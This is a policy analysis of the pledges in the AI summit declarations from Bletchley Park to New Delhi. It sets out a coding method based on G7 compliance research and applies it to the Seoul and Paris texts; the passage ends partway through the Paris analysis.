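# Accountability for earlier commitments in the AI summit declarations, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

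## The four summits and the documents they produced

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments discuss artificial intelligence with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The first four were held at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host a fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Each of the four produced one or more outcome documents, which governments or companies agreed at the meeting and published. The best known are the declarations, in which governments describe the promise and dangers of AI and, in a few places, make commitments, or pledges, to do something specific.

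### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government limited its AI Safety Summit to the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. On the first day, 1 November, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed the Bletchley Declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies in response, which might differ between countries. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

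The British hosts also issued the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) on their own authority. It records the discussions but does not commit anyone else, even politically. A minister reported two further results to the UK Parliament: a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the UK's AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models and studies their risks.

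### Seoul, May 2024

The Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom chaired the second summit together and widened its theme to safety, innovation and inclusivity. Leaders, ministers and companies each agreed a separate text, and the lists of names differ, though people often speak of "the Seoul commitments" as if they were one set.

Leaders met on 21 May and agreed the Seoul Declaration. Its signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. An annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, adds their shared ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the full text of both.

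The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which is longer and more specific than the leaders' Declaration. They said they planned to identify severe-risk thresholds, the levels at which a frontier model's risk would be severe without mitigation, and aimed to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The list of countries is close to Bletchley's, but adds Mexico and New Zealand and omits Brazil, China and Ireland. The leaders' Declaration does not include the threshold pledge, and China never made it.

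The companies' text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, is a set of voluntary pledges that 16 AI developers made at the summit and others joined later. Its central element is the safety framework, in which a developer publishes how it measures severe risks and what it does when a limit is reached. Governments did not sign the pledges, and leaders only noted them in the Seoul Declaration, but governments had a large part in bringing them about. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, credits states with securing the companies' promise to present their frameworks in Paris. The companies came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, which was not a party to either government text.

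### Paris, February 2025

France called the third meeting, on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Participants came from more than 100 countries, and the agenda was broader than at the earlier summits. In the joint statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories, the governments set out six priorities, including access to AI, its effects on work, its energy use and the avoidance of market concentration. They also announced a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on AI and jobs. The statement covers safety, the focus of the first summit, in a short paragraph near the end.

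Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the third declaration. The United States did not, nor did the United Kingdom, which had started the series. Four other Bletchley signatories are missing from the list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. China signed, as did India, which had co-chaired the summit with France and would host the next one.

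The Bletchley and Seoul texts each mentioned the following summit. The Paris statement ended by listing a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO ethics forum in Thailand and two other upcoming events, but did not mention the next summit in its own series.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in the Global South, as Fortune noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and its theme was spreading AI's benefits. The declaration is dated 19 February, but the Indian government announced its adoption two days later, after the summit had closed. Its sections follow seven "Chakras", or pillars: human capital, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth.

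Under most of these headings, the endorsing governments take note of or recognise a voluntary scheme, such as a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a library of successful applications (the Global AI Impact Commons) or a collection of security tools and benchmarks (the Trusted AI Commons). Few sentences oblige anyone to do anything, so a later summit has much less to check here than in the Seoul ministers' text.

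Companies again produced a document of their own, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The name is similar to that of the Seoul commitments, but the content is different. Under the first of its two pledges, the companies will gather evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

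### Who endorsed what

The table covers the texts that groups of governments agreed. It leaves out the British Chair's Summary and the two sets of company pledges.

| Outcome document | Countries | Organisations | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 (29 since New Zealand joined in October 2024) | EU | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, 21 May 2024 | 10 | EU | yes | yes | no |
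| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 | EU | yes | yes | no |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | EU, African Union Commission | no | no | yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 at first, 90 by May 2026 | EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development | yes | yes | yes |

Only the first and last declarations carry the names of the United States, the United Kingdom and China together. If the ministers' text is used for Seoul and New Zealand's late signature at Bletchley is counted, 19 countries and the European Union appear on all four lists, including France, Germany, India, Japan, the Republic of Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The changes in signatories matter for any judgement about broken promises. If a Seoul pledge is missing from the Paris statement, that is evidence about what France and Japan were willing to sign in 2025, but not about the United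 States, which signed nothing there.

Reports give different totals for the New Delhi Declaration because countries kept joining and writers counted different things. On 21 February 2026, the Indian public broadcaster gave the total as 88 countries and international organisations in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) broke that down into 86 countries and two organisations. On 24 February, the Indian IT ministry said that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had since joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

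The figure of 89 has two origins. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries and the two organisations, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM instead used 89 for the countries alone among the 91. The copy of the declaration on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) had 92 names by May 2026, after Colombia was added. So 88, 89 and 91 are each correct for some date or way of counting, but "88 countries" and "91 countries" are always wrong because those totals include the two organisations.

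### Texts without legal force

None of these documents is a treaty. They have no clauses on ratification, entry into force or the settlement of disputes, and a government that ignores its pledge breaks no law. The British government files the Bletchley Declaration under "policy paper". A country can join by having its name added to the list of countries, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit.

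The wording is cautious even for voluntary texts. The Seoul ministers "plan to" work on thresholds "with the ambition of" producing proposals. The New Delhi text is a few pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times, three of them together with "non-binding". A signatory that does nothing risks no more than embarrassment, and that only if somebody remembers the pledge and asks about it.

### Hosts in place of a secretariat

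Unlike many international processes, the AI summits have no permanent secretariat to keep the files, circulate drafts and remind members of what they agreed. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the series has no governing framework, central secretariat or coordinating body, and no mechanism that tracks deliverables from one summit to the next. The July 2026 update of the Oxford memo, also titled *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), similarly describes informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat.

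*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, gives a more favourable account, describing the summits as having moved from ad hoc gatherings to a more structured, recurring process. The Oxford memo of 2025 likewise credits the regular rhythm of the meetings with keeping governments and companies accountable, and the companies' promise in Seoul to report in Paris is a fair example. But the memo's evidence comes from the first two summits. The United Kingdom hosted Bletchley and co-chaired Seoul, so it could carry its own unfinished work from one to the other. India could do the same between Paris, which it co-chaired, and New Delhi, which it hosted. But no government chaired both Seoul and Paris, and the memo warns that later hosts might lack the early hosts' expertise in AI safety.

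The summits have no secretariat, so the host sets the theme, sends the invitations and leads the drafting. The drafting is the hardest of these to document because governments negotiate the text in private. One draft did become public, a revised *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) that the secretariat of the Council of the EU circulated to national delegations on 10 February 2026, nine days before the date on the New Delhi Declaration. It differs from the final version in little more than spelling, punctuation and the blanks left for the endorsers. Neither the draft nor its cover note names an author, but the seven Chakras, the three "Sutras" and the Sanskrit mottos leave little doubt that the text began with India, the host. The word "revised" indicates at least one earlier version, but how much other governments changed the text is unknown.

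Even the choice of host is informal. According to *AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council offered in January 2026 to host the 2027 summit in Geneva and left the final decision to the New Delhi meeting, where the Swiss president announced it. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo.

The plans for Geneva show how much a host decides. The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026) reported that Switzerland wants ministers responsible for AI to attend rather than heads of state, and will invite representatives of the earlier hosts.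 The responsible minister, Albert Rösti, is aiming for a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later in the Emirates, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). It would be the first text since Seoul's that a host had planned with the next summit's in mind.

Members of every group in the Swiss lower house have called for verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. One of them, Gerhard Andrey, wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government recommends accepting their motion.

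The gaps between the summits have grown, from under seven months between Bletchley and Seoul to sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva, so anyone who wants to raise an unkept pledge now waits longer for the next occasion. Each summit also has a new host, which drafts the declaration around its own theme, and a partly different set of signatories. Nobody is charged with keeping a record of the commitments, so the declarations are the first place to look for whether governments reported on their earlier promises, repeated them, mentioned them in passing or left them out.

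## Listing the pledges and setting rules for comparing the texts

A fair comparison of the declarations has to begin with the older texts, because a reader who works backwards from New Delhi will notice the pledges that later declarations mention and overlook those they omit. The first step is to list the commitments in the Bletchley and Seoul documents. The second is to classify how each later text treats each commitment.

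The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has long experience of listing summit pledges. Since 1996 it has published yearly reports on how far G7 governments keep their promises, and sister groups do the same for the G20 and the BRICS countries. The G7 group's *Background on Compliance Assessments* explains that a fixed definition of a commitment serves to separate firm agreements from "the often vague language of communiqués". The AI declarations also contain plenty of vague language.

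### What counts as a commitment

The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), the rulebook that the Toronto groups share, currently defines a commitment as a "discrete, precise, politically binding and future oriented" statement of intent that summit members express publicly and agree to collectively. According to the G7 Research Group, George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels pioneered the idea and Ella Kokotsis codified it.

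Discreteness means that each separate action or goal counts as one commitment, so a sentence that joins two different actions with "and" usually contains two. Precision means that an outsider could identify and measure the action or goal. "Peace" or "prosperity" alone is too general. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments resolve to work together to ensure "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI". That sentence fails the precision test despite its strong verb, because nobody could establish whether the governments had succeeded.

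A commitment must also concern future action, so the Seoul ministers' praise for the work of their Korean and British co-chairs does not count. It must apply to the governments that make it, a quality the Toronto researchers call "we-ness". The Bletchley signatories encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but this does not qualify because it is a request to AI developers. The remaining criterion is that the statement binds its members politically, and whether it does depends mostly on the verb.

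### How verbs grade a promise

The Toronto manual sorts verbs into three columns. "Commit", "agree", "pledge", "will" and "intend to" make a commitment. "Support", "promote" and "encourage" do in some contexts. "Welcome", "urge", "look forward to", "recognize the importance" and "note" do not. The columns are nearly the same in the G7 Research Group's *Compliance Coding Manual 2020* (2020), although "note" is a later addition.

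These distinctions are all between pledges that are not legally binding. A Council of Europe table of terminology shows that when British officials do not want a text to be a treaty, they write "will" instead of "shall", "commitments" instead of "obligations", and "accept", "approve" or "decide" instead of "agree". The word "commitment" is therefore a sign that the drafters wanted no legal duty. The Bletchley Declaration contains neither "shall" nor "agree".

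The three columns omit "resolve" and "plan", the verbs in several of the most important AI pledges. The manual's dictionary lists "resolve" but leaves its entry blank. When a verb is unlisted, the researchers look up its meaning and group it with the listed verbs closest in meaning. They classed "strive", which G20 leaders used in Osaka in 2019, as strong because the dictionary gave "try hard". By the same method, "resolve" is a strong verb like "are determined to", because it means to decide firmly. "Plan to" belongs with "intend to", which counts as a commitment.

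The manual has only two grades, high and low. Three suit the AI texts better, because their authors rely so much on the middle of the range:

- Firm: the signatories state a decision, as in "resolve to", "are committed to" or "will".
- Planned: they state an intention that they could revise, as in "plan to", "intend to" or "aim".
- Soft: they express a hope or general backing, as in "with the ambition of", "support" or "look forward to". Such a sentence counts as a pledge only if it names an act that the signatories control and that an outsider could check.

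The verbs "recognise", "acknowledge" and "note" rank below these and do not count as pledges. The Seoul Ministerial Statement refers to identifying severe-risk thresholds in both ways. In paragraph 1.2, ministers "acknowledge our role" in identifying them, which is not a pledge. In paragraph W3, they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify them, which is a pledge. The phrase "with the ambition of" comes later in the same sentence and applies only to the proposals that were to be ready before the Paris summit. A government that worked on thresholds but produced no proposal in time would have missed an ambition but kept to its plan.

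There is some evidence that the choice of verb predicts what governments do. John Kirton and Jessica Rapson, whose 2020 work the manual summarises, coded the verbs in more than 200 G20 commitments and found that strong wording was the best predictor of compliance among the factors they tested. The manual also lists compliance scores for 29 G20 climate commitments, on a scale from −1 for no compliance to +1 for full compliance. The 13 with strong verbs average 0.61 and the 16 with weak verbs 0.23. This does not prove that strong verbs make governments act, since governments may save them for things they already mean to do.

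A strongly worded pledge can also require very little. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders say they "will actively include" a wide range of stakeholders in conversations about AI governance, a pledge that almost any conference would satisfy.

### One pledge examined in full

In the UK government's published text of the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories "resolve to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The sentence passes all five tests but leaves much unspecified.

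The promise applies to every signatory, including the EU, because a closing note in the Declaration extends the words "governments" and "countries" to international organisations acting within their powers. Under the Declaration, no signatory has a larger share of the work, and none undertakes to lead, host or fund the network.

The signatories promise to support a network, not to create one, and support could mean giving money, staff or data, or just praising the network in a speech. The pledge names both a means (the network) and a goal (the best available science for policymakers), and the Toronto researchers rate commitments that name both as the most ambitious kind. But the network "encompasses and complements existing and new" collaboration, so a government that already had a joint research project under way could argue that it was supporting the network on the day it signed.

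This pledge has no deadline. The Toronto groups measure their chosen commitments over the year after a summit, which provides a default deadline when a text sets none. For the AI summits, the natural deadline is the next meeting, which for this pledge was the Seoul summit.

The first step in checking whether the governments kept the pledge is to look for a network, meaning a body with named members that meets, shares results or tests models, and that works on frontier AI safety in particular. The network must also be "internationally inclusive", which a club of a dozen rich countries would not be. The second step is to check each signatory. The Toronto manual ranks the evidence of government action from an official's verbal reference to the commitment, through assigning an official to it and attending meetings, up to money, staff and new programmes. Almost every government would pass if a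 speech were enough, so a more useful standard for this pledge is that a national body takes part in the network or that the government pays for some of its work.

### Twelve pledges from Bletchley and Seoul

The table applies the same questions more briefly to twelve pledges. "Seoul leaders" are the governments behind the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Statement of Intent, and "Seoul ministers" are those behind the Ministerial Statement. The Seoul wording comes from the Australian government's published texts. The ministers' pledges are worded identically in "The World and Japan" Database's copy, *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

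| No. | Pledge and key wording | Who promised | Deadline | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate on frontier AI risks, including at future summits ("resolve to intensify and sustain") | Bletchley signatories | none | firm |
| 2 | Build risk-based national policies ("our agenda … will focus on") | Bletchley signatories | none | planned |
| 3 | Support an international research network ("resolve to support") | Bletchley signatories | none | firm |
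| 4 | Keep up an inclusive global dialogue on AI ("resolve to sustain") | Bletchley signatories | none | firm |
| 5 | Meet again ("look forward to") | Bletchley signatories | end of 2024 | soft |
| 6 | Back AI safety institutes and the links between them ("support", "strive to promote") | Seoul leaders | none | soft |
| 7 | Develop an international network for the science of AI safety ("shared ambition to develop") | Seoul leaders | none | soft |
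| 8 | Coordinate work on safety science and report progress ("intend to coordinate") | Seoul leaders | none | planned |
| 9 | Share best practices and evaluation datasets, and set testing guidelines together ("plan to share") | Seoul ministers | none | planned |
| 10 | Produce further scientific reports on AI risk ("resolve to work together") | Seoul ministers | none, but they expected the first report's final version before the Paris summit | firm |
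| 11 | Identify severe-risk thresholds ("plan to collaborate", "with the ambition of") | Seoul ministers | proposals before the Paris summit in February 2025 | planned |
| 12 | Promote AI education and capacity-building ("are committed to promoting") | Seoul ministers | none | firm |

Some of these entries involve a judgement. Pledge 2 uses the strong verb "will", but the signatories promise only that their agenda will focus on policies, and the Toronto rules exclude sentences that merely set an agenda. The wording is specific enough to keep, because each government can either have such a policy or not, but the pledge can be graded no higher than "planned". Pledge 6 is graded by its first verb, "support". The Toronto method would have made it strong if the grade had followed "strive" instead. Pledge 5 would fail if the manual were applied mechanically, because "look forward to" is in its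 third column. It belongs in the list because it has a date and the signatories could bring it about themselves.

Pledge 10 goes back further than the table shows. The UK government (2023), as chair, issued a statement on 2 November 2023 recording that the participating countries had agreed to support the scientific report, which is not in the Bletchley Declaration. The Toronto groups also draw commitments from chairs' summaries, but a chair's text is only the host's account of what others agreed. Six months later the Seoul ministers included future reports in their own text, using the verb "resolve", so it is safer to hold them to that version.

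The list leaves out most of the Seoul ministers' statements about innovation and inclusivity, and a strict reading of the rule about "and" would split several of its rows in two. The Toronto groups were also selective, assessing 20 of the 150 commitments they counted at the 2025 G7 summit in Kananaskis. The total of twelve therefore has no meaning of its own, but it is important to use the same list for every later declaration.

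All three dates in the table come with soft wording. Governments "look forward to" meeting in 2024 and to the final scientific report, and have "the ambition" of proposing thresholds before Paris. None of the five firm pledges has a delivery date. The ministers' strongest phrase, "We are committed", occurs four times in their statement, always about innovation, education or the spread of AI's benefits. In the section on safety, they "affirm", "recognize", "plan" and "aim".

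Pledge 8 is the only one in which governments intended to report on their own work. It lists "report progress" alongside efficiency, priorities and standards, and the leaders did not specify who would report to whom. In the Toronto manual, a "remit mandate" is a clause in which leaders promise to assess progress on a commitment, usually at a later summit. The Bletchley and Seoul texts contain no such clause, so later hosts had no standing instruction to review earlier pledges.

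### How to classify a later declaration

Each pledge then needs a code for each later summit. Taking the Seoul texts together, the five Bletchley pledges face three later summits and the seven Seoul pledges face two, which makes 29 judgements. The coder reads the whole of the later document and stops at the first of these descriptions that fits:

1. Reviewed: the later text reports a fact about how governments or others have carried out the pledge, such as something they published, set up, paid for or failed to finish.
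2. Reaffirmed: the signatories promise the same act again, as something they still have to do or will keep doing.
3. Cited: the text names the earlier summit, document or pledge, but adds neither a fact about delivery nor a renewed promise.
4. Dropped: none of the above applies, and governments have neither fulfilled the pledge nor withdrawn it.

"Reviewed" comes first because it is the only one of the four codes that covers information about what happened. A sentence that welcomed "the progress made since Bletchley" would be a citation, because praise does not count as review, whereas one that gave the number of countries in the research network would be a review, even if the number was disappointing. If a declaration both reports on a pledge and renews it, the coder marks it "reviewed" and notes the renewal.

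Scholars of the G7 disagree about how much a renewed promise is worth. The Toronto rules count "reaffirm" and "reiterate" as weak commitments, on the grounds that governments that repeat a pledge have probably not met it and are not agreeing to do more. Juricevic (2000), in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, likewise classed "We reaffirm our commitment" as maintaining the status quo. But Nicholas Bayne has argued that summits succeed through repetition, because hard problems take longer than a year. Both views can hold for different pledges. The Toronto manual also gives another reason to record renewals: a pledge nobody repeats would normally expire or dwindle. This matters especially for the AI summits, which have no secretariat to keep an unrepeated pledge alive.

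The "cited" code is the easiest to qualify for. A single mention of the Bletchley summit in a preamble keeps all its unfulfilled pledges out of the "dropped" column, even if the drafters had none of them in mind. Coders should therefore record whether the text names the summit, the document or the particular pledge. Naming the research network is much stronger evidence that the drafters remembered a pledge than naming Bletchley, even if the mention of Bletchley counts as citing five pledges.

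### Difficult cases

**Fulfilled pledges.** If governments have kept a pledge, later silence about it does not count as dropping it. For example, the signatories met again within the year at the Seoul summit in May 2024, so silence about pledge 5 in Paris or New Delhi is not a failure. The coder removes a fulfilled pledge from later comparisons and records the date and the evidence. This rule applies only to pledges with an end point, such as holding a meeting or producing a set of proposals. Pledges to sustain a dialogue or cooperate on risk have no end point, so they stay on the list until someone withdraws them. If a later text mentions a fulfilled pledge, the coder still marks it "reviewed".

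Later drafters rarely copy an old sentence, so a pledge counts as reaffirmed if the new sentence would require the same act concerning the same thing, even in different words. For the threshold pledge, a promise to "agree the levels of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without safeguards" would count, although it omits the word "threshold". A promise to "address the risks of advanced AI" would not, because a government could keep it without identifying any such level.

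The verb matters here too. If a later text merely recognises the importance of research networks, it mentions the subject but commits no government to do anything. If it also does not name the earlier pledge or summit, coders mark the pledge "dropped" and note that the subject came up. Without this rule, a declaration could seem to have kept every promise just by mentioning every topic. Coders tend to resist the rule because it looks harsh on a text that plainly discusses the right topic.

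**General phrases.** A general phrase does not count as a citation if a reader who had never heard of a particular pledge could not find it from the phrase. This rule excludes "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", which occurs four times in the Bletchley Declaration, and "taking advantage of existing initiatives" in the Seoul Statement of Intent, although later drafters could defend such wording as covering everything that came before. "The commitments made at previous AI summits" would barely count, because it refers to a definite set of documents.

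The Toronto researchers presume that every member should comply with a summit's commitments, including those that name only some members. That is reasonable for the G7, whose membership hardly changes, but not for the AI summits, whose signatories vary. Velasco and colleagues describe Seoul as having brought together the same 28 participants as Bletchley, and the Seoul ministers' statement does have 28 endorsers, counting the EU. But the lists differ, since China endorsed the Bletchley declaration and not the ministers' statement, while Mexico did the reverse. If the ministers left out a Bletchley pledge, that is no evidence about China's position, and any pledge they repeated was new for Mexico.

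Each comparison therefore needs both a code for the text and a list of the governments to which the code applies. The code applies only to governments that endorsed both documents, and the others are marked "not applicable". Omitting the list leads to headlines that unfairly blame governments that were absent and credit newcomers with a consistency they have had no chance to show.

### Why two people should code separately

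These rules still leave room for judgement, and a single coder cannot tell whether the results reflect the texts or a personal reading of the rules. Two people should therefore classify all the pairs without seeing each other's answers. If they work together, the more confident one tends to decide, and their agreement is then not evidence that the results reflect the texts.

The simplest measure is the share of pairs on which the two coders gave the same answer. Its weakness is that people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, the formula is

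κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each coder used each category. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that coders A and B each classify 20 pairs of an earlier pledge and a later text:

| | B: reviewed | B: reaffirmed | B: cited | B: dropped | A's total |
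|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reviewed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A: reaffirmed | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| A: cited | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A: dropped | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| B's total | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 20 |

The two coders agree in the 1 + 4 + 3 + 7 = 15 cases on the diagonal, so Pₒ = 15/20 = 0.75. Multiplying their totals for each category, adding the products and dividing by 20 squared gives a chance agreement of (2×1 + 5×5 + 5×5 + 8×9) / 400 = 124/400 = 0.31. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.44/0.69, or about 0.64.

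Whether 0.64 is good enough depends partly on convention. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study, applied the scale to doctors reading scans but acknowledges that the bands are arbitrary.

Kappa can also look surprisingly low when one category dominates, which could easily happen with declarations that ignore most earlier pledges. In a second invented example, each coder marks 18 of 20 pairs as dropped and two as cited, and they agree on 17 of the dropped pairs and one of the cited. Their agreement is 18/20, or 0.90, which is higher than in the first example. But agreement expected by chance is (18×18 + 2×2) / 400 = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. The coders agree on most of the dropped pledges but are much less reliable at identifying the few that are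 cited. Because simple agreement tends to overstate how well coders agree and kappa tends to understate it, *Assessing human–nature connection* used both, and a comparison of summit texts should do the same.

The disagreements are often more useful than the score. In the first example, three of the five are cases where one coder chose "cited" and the other "dropped", which suggests that A and B disagree about how specific a reference must be. They should compare the passages, tighten that rule and recode the affected pairs, but still publish the agreement figures from before they talked.

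## What the Seoul and Paris declarations did with earlier pledges

Seoul is the easier of the two summits to code because only the five Bletchley pledges predate its texts. All twelve pledges on the list existed by the Paris summit, almost nine months later.

### Seoul

The leaders and ministers at Seoul both referred to Bletchley near the start of their texts. The leaders said they were "building on the work laid out" there, in a sentence that also places innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. The ministers acknowledged "the achievements initiated" at Bletchley but listed none. The Australian government's copy of the three Seoul texts never mentions the Bletchley Declaration by name. These references count as citations of all five pledges, and a pledge can receive a higher code only on the basis of other passages.

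The ministers came closest to a review when they wrote about science. They "note the publication" of the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, the first version of the study led by Yoshua Bengio. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), the chair's statement that announced the study at Bletchley, described the countries' support for it as part of their commitment in the Declaration to cooperate and build a shared understanding of frontier risks. Pledge 1, on cooperation, is coded "reviewed" because the ministers stated a fact about how governments had carried it out, even though "note" is a weak verb.

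The ministers' review is still thin. They did not say which governments had put experts on the report's advisory panel. Pledge 1 also promised to broaden cooperation "with further countries", but the ministers did not mention that Brazil, China and Ireland were missing from their own list. They did renew the pledge by planning to work together on thresholds for severe risks.

Pledge 2, on risk-based national policies, counts only as "cited". The ministers "recognize our role to establish frameworks" for managing frontier risks at home, which does not commit them to establishing any. The leaders intended to use scientific assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate", but this does not require a government without a policy to adopt one. A lenient coder could argue for "reviewed", because the Bletchley signatories counted "relevant public sector capability" as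 part of these policies, and the Seoul leaders commended "the collective work to create or expand" bodies such as AI safety institutes. But the leaders named no institute or country, so their praise does not report what any particular government had done.

Pledge 3, on the research network, has different codes for different Seoul governments. The leaders stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" for the science of AI safety. This reaffirms the Bletchley pledge because it concerns the same kind of act, although "resolve" became "ambition" and an "internationally inclusive" network became one among "key partners". The ministers wrote only of partnerships between safety institutes, in a sentence about making their work compatible. The pledge is therefore coded "reaffirmed" for the ten countries and the EU that endorsed the leaders' text, and "cited" for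 the fifteen other Bletchley signatories whose ministers were in Seoul.

The leaders at Seoul clearly reaffirmed Pledge 4, to sustain an inclusive global dialogue. They aimed to strengthen cooperation through the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD and other bodies, and promised to include a wide range of stakeholders. Pledge 5, to meet again in 2024, counts as "reviewed" by default, because the leaders recorded the date of their meeting and called the next one "our third gathering", as they would have in almost any text agreed in Seoul.

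The most specific reference to Bletchley concerns a document outside the list of twelve. In the annex, the leaders acknowledged the Bletchley chair's statement on safety testing, which the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out in full. The statement came from the same ten countries and the EU that later agreed the Seoul Declaration. At Bletchley, in a session with ten AI companies, these governments had said they would plan to share the results of model evaluations with countries where a model was to be deployed, if they could do so safely. They would also explore secondments of staff and work towards shared testing methods. In the annex, similar steps "may include" exchanging evaluations, datasets and information about models. The annex does not mention secondments or the plan to share results with the countries where a model will be used.

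The Seoul ministers' text repeated a phrase from the Bletchley chair's statement in weaker form. At Bletchley, governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". In Seoul, a larger group recognised an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", and only for models that could pose severe risks. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) had described the Bletchley session as an agreement on state-led testing before release. In Seoul, neither leaders nor ministers reported whether any government had tested a model since. The annex mentions the testing plan by name but does not review it.

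The Chair's Summary also lists eight areas of discussion, described as more ambitious policies, for later summits, including those in Korea and France. They include putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing and requiring developers to prove a model safe before deployment once it passes a capability threshold. The Seoul ministers planned to identify thresholds, which relates to the second idea, but they did not propose blocking any model, and they left out the legal footing. This report does not code the absence of these ideas because they were only discussion items in the host's own account, but their absence shows how quickly the agenda narrowed, even between two summits that shared a chair.

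### Paris

The signatories in Paris covered both earlier summits in a single sentence. They "commend the role" of Bletchley and Seoul, which they call essential for international cooperation on AI safety, and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The sentence has no information on whether those commitments were kept and does not renew them, so it can be rated "cited" at most.

eTrade for all, a development partnership for online trade, published a commentary that describes "noted" as diplomatic language just short of ignoring. That is right about the verb but misses its history. The Seoul leaders also only noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The difference is one of timing. In Seoul the companies had only just made their pledges, and there was nothing yet to report. By February 2025 there was.

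It is also unclear which commitments the signatories meant. "Voluntary commitments" most naturally means the companies' pledges, but everything governments promised at the two summits was voluntary too. The phrase counts as a citation on either reading, but only barely. Nine of the pledges have no better support than the sentence containing it: cooperation on frontier risks, national policies, the two research networks, safety institutes, coordination and progress reports, shared testing, scientific reports and severe-risk thresholds. Without that sentence, all nine would be coded "dropped".

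In the next sentence, the signatories promise that they "will keep addressing" the dangers that AI poses to information integrity and will go on working on transparency. A government could do both without examining a frontier model, so this does not renew pledge 1. "Keep" also suggests more continuity than there was. The Bletchley signatories had worried that frontier systems might amplify disinformation, but in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed the passage as new since 2024. It added that the signatories stopped short of concrete measures.

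Two pledges do better. One is pledge 4, on global dialogue. Participants "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate a Global Dialogue on AI governance" and an international scientific panel. This is the only commitment they expressly reaffirmed, and they credited it to the UN's Global Digital Compact, not to Bletchley. It is still close enough to pledge 4 to count, because it promises a worldwide discussion that includes existing forums. A strict coder might object that governments can hardly "initiate" a dialogue they had already resolved to "sustain".

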